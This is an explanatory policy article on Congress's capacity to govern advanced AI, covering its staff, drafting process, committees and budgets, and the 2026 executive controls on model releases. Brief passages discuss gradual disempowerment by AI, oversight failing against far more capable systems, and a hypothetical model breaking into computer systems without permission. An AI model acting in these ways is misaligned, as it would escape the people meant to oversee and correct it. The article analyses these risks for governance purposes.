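# Can Legislatures Govern Advanced AI? Proposed Institutional Reforms and What They Would Enact

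## What must a legislature be able to do to govern advanced AI?

Legislatures around the world now face demands to write rules for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the agents built on them (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). In the United States, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The same article says that Congress has no shared source of technical advice, and that lobbyists, companies and outside groups do much of the explaining.

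Reformers who want to change this use the term "legislative capacity" for the staff, expertise, information, time and procedures a legislature has for making law and overseeing the executive branch, which carries out laws. How much capacity a legislature needs depends on its work, which consists of four jobs.

### The four jobs

The most familiar ability is making law, which means deciding what people and companies must or must not do and what happens if they disobey. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is a modest example. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's running list of bills, summarizes the Act as making it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requiring platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Congress could write this law without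 knowing much about image generators because the harm is visible in the picture. Laws on advanced AI are harder to write. If the worry is that a model could help someone attack a power grid, legislators have to describe a capability that specialists measure imperfectly. They also have to define which models the law covers without including a university project or missing next year's systems.

No statute can hold all of that detail, so legislatures delegate the power to write and update the detailed rules to an agency. Senate negotiators were considering a large delegation in September 2026. Their draft would put a duty of care on AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Someone would then have to decide what counts as "unsafe", which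 tests to use and whose evidence to accept. Congress can leave those decisions to an agency, but it still has to know enough to choose a capable agency, limit its power, and notice if it misuses that power.

Legislatures notice problems through oversight, in which committees hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas to learn what agencies do with their powers and money. After the November 2026 elections, NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicted investigations of the Trump administration in both chambers. A subpoena gets a committee the documents, but the committee also needs staff who can understand them. If an agency clears a model for release and hands over its test report, someone on the staff has to notice if the agency tested an older version of the model or gave it too little time on each task to show what it could do.

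A legislature must also be able to fund what it creates, which Congress does in two steps. Authorization creates a body or programme in law, and appropriation, normally a separate act, gives it money. The Workforce of the Future Act, a bill on Steptoe's list, would authorize grants to train workers in the industries that AI affects most, but no grants could be paid until Congress also appropriated the money. Congress can also close a body without repealing its statute by withholding appropriations, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its technology advisory office. For AI, it is hard to judge how much money is needed, because government testers have to come from the same small pool of people whom Google, OpenAI and Nvidia are hiring.

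### Why Congress writes more of its own law

In most parliamentary systems, one party or coalition runs the executive and holds a majority in the legislature. Ministers propose the important bills, civil servants work out the policy, and government lawyers draft the text. Members of parliament then question, amend and vote on the bills. A British minister who wants an AI law can call on the AI Security Institute, a body of technical specialists inside the minister's own department.

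The US Constitution separates the two branches. A president can ask for a law, and agencies often send drafts to Capitol Hill, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and the majority may belong to the other party and have little reason to trust the draft. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the system leaves Congress to write the laws even though members and their staff are not usually at "the bleeding edge" of science and technology. Borrowed expertise goes less far in such a system. (It has limits in a parliament too, since members who rely on a ministry's experts are poorly placed to question the ministry.)

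Congress has built several nonpartisan support agencies to make up the difference. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions and writes background studies. *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of CRS products on the subject, includes long reports, videos and a legal note on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits how agencies spend money and run programmes. Since 2019 it has also had a team for technology assessment, the expert study of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost.

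### From an idea to an enforced rule

Suppose a member of the House wants AI companies to tell the government when one of their systems does something dangerous. The idea starts in the member's office, often as a vague instruction to an aide. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff keep arriving with the same problem: "my boss wants to do something on AI". The office already needs technical knowledge at this stage, to decide which events are dangerous enough to report and which companies could have them. This is probably when that knowledge matters most, because a mistake here affects every later step.

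The aide then goes to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn policies into statutory text. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* describes a confidential, nonpartisan service with about 50 attorneys, who give priority to bills close to a committee vote, a floor vote or final negotiation between the chambers. A new idea may therefore wait if no hearing is expected. The drafters try to express a policy faithfully but can't supply one that the member's office hasn't worked out, so the office needs to be able to tell them what counts as an "AI system".

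Drafting a reform also involves settling its legal form. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel (2026), in its introduction to drafting, lists four forms of legislation, of which only bills and joint resolutions make law. Simple and concurrent resolutions cover matters such as a chamber's own rules and statements of opinion. A reporting duty on companies needs a bill, which must pass both chambers and go to the president, whereas the House can create its own AI committee by simple resolution.

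Once the member introduces the bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more standing committees, the permanent panels that each cover a range of subjects. Most bills stop there, and most of the AI bills that Steptoe listed in May 2026 had not advanced past introduction. If the chair takes the bill up, the committee holds hearings and then a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. A small amendment can make a bill ineffective. For example, if members raise the threshold from models that cost $100 million to train to models that cost $1 billion, the duty might cover almost nobody. Members need an adviser at the markup who can explain such effects and who does not work for a company that the bill would bind. When the committee approves the bill, CBO estimates its cost.

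Party leaders decide whether the bill reaches the House floor. If the House passes it, the Senate has to pass the same text, or the two chambers have to negotiate until their versions match. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share the images, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, but Steptoe had recorded no House vote on it by early May. Negotiators can rewrite a definition late in the process, so the technical check on wording has to continue to the end. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

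After an incident-reporting bill is signed, Congress still has to appropriate money for the agency in charge. The agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, including the companies' lawyers and engineers, and issues a final rule that specifies what a report must contain and how a company files it. The agency can then start to read reports, pursue missing ones and impose fines, which companies may challenge in court. It needs expert staff for all of this, and Congress needs its own experts to judge whether the reports are useful.

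### Capacity, will and authority

A legislature may do nothing about AI because it lacks the capacity to act well, the will to act, or the authority to act. These problems call for different remedies, and proposals to strengthen Congress deal mainly with capacity.

Hammond's callers have the will to legislate but not the capacity, because their bosses want a bill and nobody in the office knows what should go in it. Kosar describes nearly the reverse. He told Transformer that Congress has the constitutional authority to make its support agencies any size it likes and could easily pay for more expertise, but that members "don't seem to want to". In September 2026, when AI companies' own leaders were issuing grim warnings, House leaders split openly over whether Congress should act. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that the companies could slow down by themselves if they wished and didn't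 need government to tell them to. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), which quotes both, found that the parties did not agree on whether regulation was a task for Congress at all, a disagreement that hiring more engineers would not have settled.

A lack of authority seldom stops Congress, although it rarely makes law alone because the president can veto its bills. State legislatures have less secure authority. The Trump administration wants federal rules to preempt, or override, state AI laws, which many Democrats and some Republicans oppose. Preemption could prevent a state from enforcing its statute even if the state had hired excellent staff and written the law carefully.

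The categories overlap. A member who doesn't understand the subject may prefer not to legislate on it, and a majority that doesn't want to regulate has little reason to pay for experts.

### What a proposal has to contain

Legislative content is the part of a proposal that a legislature can enact. It has seven elements, and two versions of an invented proposal show what each one adds.

The incomplete version: "AI companies should report dangerous incidents to the government."

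The complete version reads, "From January 1, 2028, a company that has spent over $100 million on training an AI model shall report to the Department of Commerce, within 72 hours, any incident in which that model enters a computer system without permission. The Department may fine a company up to $1 million for each day that a report is late. Congress authorizes $10 million a year for this work. The duty ends after five years unless Congress renews it."

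| Element | Incomplete version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound or created | "AI companies", undefined | Companies that spent over $100 million on training a model |
| Duty or power | To report, with no deadline | To report within 72 hours |
| Trigger | "Dangerous incidents", undefined | The model enters a computer system without permission |
| Enforcer | "The government" | Department of Commerce, with power to fine |
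| Money | None | $10 million a year authorized, still to be appropriated |
| Start date | None | January 1, 2028 |
| Review or end date | None | Ends after five years unless renewed |

A company, an agency or a rival member can object to every figure in the longer version. In a statute, "shall" imposes a duty, "should" does not, and "may" gives a choice.

The checklist closely follows the questions professional drafters ask. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Quick Guide to Legislative Drafting* (2012) tells congressional offices to settle the problem, the scope, who will administer the policy, how to enforce it, when it starts, and how it relates to existing law. The office's newer guide has a standard clause for funding, and the American Action Forum, a policy institute that tracks federal AI bills, gives funding a column beside implementation and enforcement. A review or end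 date is less routine, but it matters more when the technology may change greatly in two years. The seven elements leave out the drafters' question about existing law, which drafters also need to ask about any AI bill that affects state law.

Statutes can have gaps. The TAKE IT DOWN Act names its targets, duties, trigger, enforcers and start dates, but it sets no end date and provides no new money, so the Federal Trade Commission has to police the platforms from its ordinary budget. A legislature may choose to leave out funding or review, but without a duty or an enforcer it has nothing to enact.

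### Where matters stand in December 2026

The strongest AI models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Little federal law governs them. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI and had passed mostly targeted provisions. Steptoe's selective list for May 2026 included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Executive orders set most national AI policy, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explained in January. Members of Congress have written longer drafts, including the nearly 270-page Great American AI Act, but in late September News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections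 was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs.

Democrats will control both chambers of the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027. They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026), and Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become Speaker. Their 56 to 44 Senate margin comes from a single report, Mann's *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), but their control of the chamber is not in doubt. Chuck Schumer won the post of majority leader on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so an AI statute will still need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes, though the House could create a committee on AI without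 either.

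## Why might reform have to come before AI is entrenched?

The new Congress could spend all of 2027 on AI bills that President Trump may veto, or it could spend part of the year on its own staff, committees and advisers. People who want it to work on itself, and soon, rely on an argument about timing:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures do.
2. Rules become harder to change once companies, agencies and voters depend on a technology.
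3. The people who gain most from AI also gain the means to block change.
4. Reforming a legislature takes years.
5. So the reform has to start early, before AI is entrenched.

AI is entrenched when the economy and politics rely on it so much that changing the rules governing it is much harder than it once was, or when those who benefit from it can block the change. The premises of the argument for reforming before then come from different writers, most of whom were not writing about congressional staffing, so applying each premise to Congress requires a further inference.

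### AI changes faster than legislatures do

Legislatures take a long time to pass a law, and the law then stays as written while the technology it governs changes. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with rules for particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text, and they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024. Congress faces a further delay because a bill that hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its sponsor has to start again.

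The gap could grow much wider. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI still does only a small share of research, so its growth hardly affects total research effort, which rises by less than 5% a year worldwide. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, the total would grow at closer to AI's rate, and they think a century's worth of technological progress would then probably arrive in less than ten years.

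When technology speeds up, people have less time to make each decision, because they don't think or learn any faster and their institutions keep to the same calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They also ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of technology arriving on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A House committee, with its recesses, notice periods and annual budget, would be similarly short of time.

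The century-in-a-decade figure is a forecast, but legislatures can fall behind technology even if that forecast is wrong. The AI Act ran into trouble in 2022, when technology was advancing at an ordinary pace.

A law can also keep pace by being general. Fraud is illegal whether it is committed by telephone, email or chatbot, and no legislature had to amend the law each time. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* argues against state bills on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that civil rights, consumer protection and tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) already cover the harms those bills address. It quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

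Existing law already covers many cases. If a bank's model turns down borrowers because of their race, lending law applies to the bank. The counterargument is that general law works best when a new tool causes a familiar kind of harm. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns capabilities that nobody has used yet. Tort law requires an injury and someone to sue, so it can't make a company submit a model to government testers before release.

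### Rules get harder to change once people depend on the technology

The classic account of this premise is by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, whose *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Decades later the deaths, pollution and traffic were obvious, but by then people had chosen homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

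Control becomes expensive because institutions adapt to the technology. Suppose a state agency buys an AI system to decide benefit claims. In the first year, it could cancel the contract and give the claims back to its caseworkers. Five years later, the caseworkers have left, the records are in the vendor's format, and the state budget depends on the savings. If legislators then want a person to decide every claim, they first have to pay to hire and train several hundred caseworkers.

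Some of this adaptation happens without a vote. Patel, in *The Algorithm and the Republic*, warns that state and local agencies are acquiring facial recognition and predictive systems through purchasing decisions that "never see a legislative floor". Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe private insurers that use algorithms to approve or deny care, including for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older Americans. This could affect about thirty million people. These examples show growing dependence that is some way short of entrenchment, because an agency can still cancel a contract.

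Congress's older checks may miss such decisions because those checks apply to people and offices. The Senate confirms the executive branch's principal officers but not lower-level employees, who can each do only limited damage. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that an AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, and argues that this is a reason to recalibrate the Senate's role.

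The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is an argument for waiting. If nobody knows what AI will do, an early statute will probably get something wrong, and it can become entrenched too. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* contrasts licensing with industry standards, which practitioners can revise as they learn, and argues that licensing is more likely to harden into "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". R Street cites an estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to what companies spend on AI. Firms that have already paid such costs may come to like rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

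This is a strong objection to regulating AI early, but a much weaker one to strengthening the legislature early, because a Congress that hires thirty engineers has not decided anything about licensing, and the engineers might well advise against it. Collingridge's own remedy also supports strengthening the legislature early. He thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, and he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later. Somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it, and a legislature without technical staff will tend to hear about its mistakes from the companies it regulates.

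### Those who gain from AI gain the means to block change

Governments need their people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, as well as to vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need is a large part of why governments stay responsive. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

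Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced AI to remove the need for people gradually, without a sudden takeover. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Money that once went to workers goes to the owners of AI systems, or in effect to the systems themselves. The companies spend part of it on lobbying and other ways of influencing policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy makes them richer. If AI profits come to supply most of the tax revenue, the state has less reason to care what its citizens want. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which bills to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is".

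The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They want faster and more representative democratic processes, among other things, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

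Their evidence consists of mechanisms and historical analogies. By their own figures, labor's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the change they predict would break with the record. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But AI companies need courts that enforce contracts, stable power grids and customers with money, and a society losing these might not keep producing better models.

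MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simpler reason to expect resistance later. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize control of the government, partly because nobody knows who would be in the group. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will start to defend their position, so a rule that could pass almost unanimously today may face rich and determined opponents.

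Capability is also a source of power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal minds. A legislature can safely delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If the agent is far more capable than the legislature, it understands the legislature much better than the legislature understands it. Rost's main case, a superintelligent AI that governs people, fails structurally on four of six tests, which include whether citizens can follow the reasons for its decisions and whether they can contest them. Checks that normally work independently start to fail together because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee.

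Congress faces the reverse situation, because what it governs may become more capable than it is. A committee still can't check a company's account of its model without staff who understand the model. But Rost thinks better institutions would not fix some of the failures, which call for new political theory. If so, more expert staff would help while the gap in ability is moderate, but perhaps not once it grows larger.

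The main objection is that legislatures have often regulated industries that were already rich and indispensable. By the 1880s railways were the largest businesses in the United States. Farmers and mines could not reach their markets without them, and the companies gave legislators free passes. Yet within months of the Supreme Court's 1886 ruling that states could not regulate rates for interstate journeys, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates and created a commission to enforce them.

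The commission then spent years with little power. In 1897, the Supreme Court held that the Act had not authorized the commission to set rates. Congress banned secret discounts to favoured customers in 1903, with support from large railways that were tired of giving them. It did not let the commission set maximum rates until the Hepburn Act of 1906, which also restricted free passes.

So an entrenched industry can lose, and dependence on it may even help its opponents. The farmers who relied on the railways were the people demanding regulation, and voters who rely on AI might do the same. But effective federal regulation came only in 1906, 19 years after the first statute, and one of the measures passed in between suited the industry. Railways also changed little in that time, so a maximum freight rate made as much sense in 1906 as in 1887, whereas a definition of a dangerous AI model might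 be outdated within a single Congress.

### Reforming a legislature takes years

MacAskill and Moorhouse list time lags among the reasons to prepare early. New institutions can take years to negotiate, people need time to learn a subject, and officials serve fixed terms, so those in office when very capable AI arrives will probably have won their posts some time before. Setting up a technical office in Congress could also take years. If both chambers agreed to create one in spring 2027, its money would come with the budget for the year beginning that October, which Congress rarely passes on time. The director might hire most of the staff during 2028, and the first thorough studies might appear in 2029.

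Andrew Hall, a political economist, thinks the preparation should go well beyond advisory offices. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he argues for AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand the world, weigh tradeoffs and contest power. The first layer would give voters and governments better information. In the second, each citizen could have an AI delegate that watches the city council, files public comments and tracks what elected representatives do between elections. Hall would add a third layer of rules because private companies own the systems and could change a delegate's behaviour at any time.

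Hall compares AI to the printing press, which helped produce modern democracy, but only after about two centuries of upheaval, including religious war. Hall doubts that society can safely take that long again. AI companies are moving faster than government, so for some time the main rules in force may be the "constitutions" that companies write for their own models. A company can interpret its constitution as well as write it, and can rewrite it the next day. Hall therefore wants people to start building institutions now. That work may well be slow. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done.

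Hall is more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues because AI gives people a means of reform as well as a reason for it. The weak point in Hall's proposal is the layer of rules, which Hall calls the most speculative. That layer requires companies to give up power, and Hall concedes that no current pressure is strong enough by itself to make them do so.

Critics could accept all of this and still object that reform would delay urgent rules. If a model might cause a disaster in 2027, an office that reports in 2029 would be too late, and members who oppose regulation can vote for a study instead. A partial reply is that the House can set up its own committee while AI statutes are stuck, because the two require different votes. But this reply fails whenever a sponsor waits for the new office before advancing a workable bill that doesn't need it, such as a simple duty to report incidents.

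Officials can't use an AI adviser until their institution has approved it, secured it and learned when to trust it. Those steps take time however capable the adviser is, which is a reason not to put off reform until AI can do the advising. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting makes sense for some problems, since there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find quickly.

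### A test from 2026: who decides when a model is released?

The Trump administration's actions on model access in 2026 partly test the argument. On 2 June the president signed an order on advanced AI and security (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

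Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny foreign nationals anywhere access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned on 1 July. The department had relied on export-control law, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a poor fit for the case. The rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who asks a model a question never sees its code or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The department also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals.

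On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group that the government had vetted, although RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". According to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), the government reportedly cleared a broad launch in July and finished its voluntary framework in early August, but did not publish it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the programme in June as involuntary preapproval in practice. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still secret.

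These events support the premise about speed. The executive went from an order to a working system of release control in about ten weeks, without a new statute.

They are weaker evidence of entrenchment, because a later president could drop the whole practice in a day. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recalls that Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office. In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), J. Benton Heath wrote in June that the current order "may come to nothing", but he also explained why the leading AI firms might want to keep it. The order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, so these firms could help choose the trusted partners and keep out competitors. They might gain more from influencing officials' discretion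 than from a statute that treats everyone alike.

The practice would be harder for Congress to undo than for a president. The president could veto any bill to limit presidential control over releases, and the Democrats can't override a veto alone. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, and perhaps to give itself an override. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down the one-chamber veto, the president could veto that override too. Congress could avoid this problem by making restrictions lapse unless it renewed them, but it would still have to get that rule into law.

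Congressional inaction also has legal effects. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress appears to have ratified the Commerce Department's view that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, by leaving the department's rules alone. A court might interpret several years of congressional silence about model access in the same way.

Few people want Congress to abolish the government's power to block AI deployments. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe ones. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Congress may therefore make the practice permanent by writing a version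 of it into law. To do that well, members would need to know which parts of the current system work, but several senators have had to write to the administration to ask what the framework contains.

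## How short of expert staff is Congress, and how could it recruit and keep them?

House staff grew slightly, from 8,831 people in 1977 to 9,247 in 2023, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023). But far fewer now work for committees, whose staff usually know a subject best. The growth went mainly to central services, such as computing and security, and to party leaders' offices.

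### How far expert staff have fallen

*Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*, given to a House subcommittee in December 2025, reports that committee staff were about 40% smaller than in 1980 and that the staffs of CRS, GAO and CBO had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* gives smaller declines, of 33% for committees since 1994 and 39% for support agencies. The figures differ because they use different baselines and cover different bodies, and one of them looks like a mistake.

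Noveck's 40% comes from Petersen's count, which covers House committees but not the Senate. No official House source tracks staff by office, so Petersen used the House telephone directories, which can miss some staff and list others who have left.

The R Street Institute's figure of a 33% fall in committee staff covers both chambers. R Street took its numbers from the Brookings Institution, a think tank that compiles them from the chambers' reports and spending records. Brookings' *Congressional Staff and Operating Expenses* (2019) shows a fall of a third between 1994 and 2015, so the figure describes Congress as it was over a decade ago.

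The claim that congressional support agencies lost 45% of their staff is harder to defend. It appears in Brookings' *Vital Stats*, a commentary on the period from 1975 to 2015, but the yearly counts in Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017) show a fall of only 34%. R Street doesn't give a start year for its figure of 39%. Staff numbers have fallen by about a third since 1994, but the fall is 39% if the count starts in 1989 and includes the Office of Technology Assessment.

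| Staff counted | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,991 (1980) | 1,170 (2023) | 41% |
| House and Senate committees | 3,004 (1994) | 1,998 (2015) | 33% |
| CRS, GAO and CBO | 5,839 (1975) | 3,833 (2015) | 34% |
| CRS, GAO, CBO and OTA | 5,768 (1994) | 3,833 (2015) | 34% |

Committee staffing in Congress fell almost at once rather than gradually. In 1995, when a new Republican majority took over, the committees' combined staff fell from 3,004 to 1,978, and twenty years later it was 1,998. GAO lost over a quarter of its staff between 1995 and 1997. Congress made these cuts deliberately, and no later majority has reversed them.

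Some of the deepest cuts affected technology. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that the House science committee lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016. Only 2% of congressional staff had a PhD, though this is a rough measure of expertise, since many good engineers don't have one. GAO's technology assessment team, by contrast, grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023.

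Kornberg and Kinsella's best example of the harm from a shortage of expert staff is a "virtual fence" of cameras, radar and sensors on the Mexican border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011, and it never worked properly. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but apparently nobody raised them in oversight, and Congress relied on assurances from Boeing, the contractor. An engineer on the committee staff might have asked to see the test results. But members might have ignored the engineer because they wanted a fence.

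### What senior staff think

Reformers often support the case for more expertise with a 2016 survey of senior staff in members' offices. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices, conducted the survey between August and October. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reported that 81% of respondents thought access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch was "very important", while 24% were "very satisfied" with it.

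The usual quotation leaves out another 44% of staff who were somewhat satisfied. Only 19% were dissatisfied. Members also need time to read expert advice, and staff were much unhappier about time. Sixty-two percent were dissatisfied with the time and resources members had to understand and debate legislation, and just 6% were very satisfied.

Only about 11% of those invited to take the survey replied, and roughly 130 people answered these questions. Goldschmidt warned that the results represented only the people who took part. The survey took place six years before ChatGPT came out.

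Two more rounds followed. For the first, used in the Partnership for Public Service's *State of the Congress 2022* (2022), the organizers chose 128 respondents partly on the recommendation of former staff, rather than by open invitation, according to FedManager's *'Exemplary' Staffers Believe Congress Isn’t Functioning Properly, Citing Polarization*. In the second, in late 2023, 138 of about 2,700 people invited responded, a rate of 5%.

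The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* reports that the share of staffers who were very satisfied with nonpartisan expertise rose from 12% in 2022 to 32% in 2023. In *State of the Congress 2024*, Goldschmidt (2024) thinks recent House reforms probably explain the improvement. The reforms may have helped, but the two groups surveyed were small and the organizers recruited them differently. The 2023 percentages also leave out people who were neutral or didn't know. Calculated the same way, the 2016 figure would be about 28%, so opinion may have changed little in seven years. The question also covers all subjects together, so an aide who is very satisfied with CRS's work on taxes might still have nobody to ask about AI.

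### How Congress pays its staff

Congress funds its staff through the Legislative Branch appropriations bill, one of twelve annual spending bills. Each House member receives an allowance for salaries, office costs and travel, and may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as part-timers. The average office had 15 people in 2023, by Petersen's count, and only about eight of them worked in Washington. Those eight had to handle every policy area, the press and the member's schedule. Senators have a similar account. Each chamber sets separate budgets for its committees by resolution.

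A member who wants to hire an AI specialist therefore has to cut something else, often help for constituents. In the Partnership for Public Service's survey, about half the staff working for each party said a member's most important role was solving constituents' problems. Only 22% of those working for Democrats named lawmaking. A bigger allowance might well pay for more caseworkers rather than AI specialists.

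GAO's proposed budget can also change a great deal within a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* records that the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 in May 2026, by 34 votes to 28. The bill would have cut GAO's funding by 25%, to $611.9 million, according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. The committee's Democrats said this would eliminate over 1,000 jobs. By mid-November the proposal was instead an increase of nearly 6%, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026).

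Appropriators released a more generous text on 8 December. Nehls (2026), in *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*, calculates that it would raise legislative branch funding by 15%. House members' allowances would grow by $225 million, to $1.075 billion, and the senators' account would go from $645 million to $814 million. House committees would get nearly $320 million, compared with $216 million in the earlier bill, a rise of almost half (Nehls calls it nearly a third). Both chambers still had to pass the text. It is part of a larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would keep most of the government running until 19 March 2027.

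If the bill passes, it could pay for the largest increase in congressional staff in decades. But committees and members will decide how to spend the money, and they could use it for raises, press officers or investigators.

### Why experts leave or never come

Transformer points out that AI companies offer salaries and stock that Congress can't match. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research engineering jobs at around $300,000 or more before stock. Until 2021, no House aide could earn more than a member, whose salary Congress had frozen at $174,000 in 2009. Speaker Nancy Pelosi then removed that limit and capped staff pay at $199,300 instead.

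Most aides earn much less than the pay ceiling. Furnas and LaPira found in *Congressional Brain Drain* that the House budget for office staff fell by 10% between 2013 and 2017, and that pay had declined for legislative, communications and administrative staff since 2008. Many aides treat the job as a step towards a better-paid one. About half of those who plan to move to the private sector want to become lobbyists, so Congress often trains people who later lobby it.

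Higher salaries would help with only part of the problem. In the 2023 survey, 81% of senior staff felt overwhelmed by their jobs. About half of the Democrats and 44% of the Republicans were considering leaving because of heated rhetoric from the other party, and 59% of the Republicans were considering it because of rhetoric from their own party. One House chief of staff cited burnout and dysfunction as well as pay that was not "anywhere close to what they could make elsewhere".

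Still, Congress doesn't need to outbid OpenAI for its best researchers. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that congressional offices won't attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but could hire people who know much more than the average legislator. A committee needs someone who can read a company's safety tests and notice if one is missing. People who can do that also work in universities, government laboratories and ordinary software firms, where the pay is often closer to what Congress could offer.

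### Five ways to add expertise

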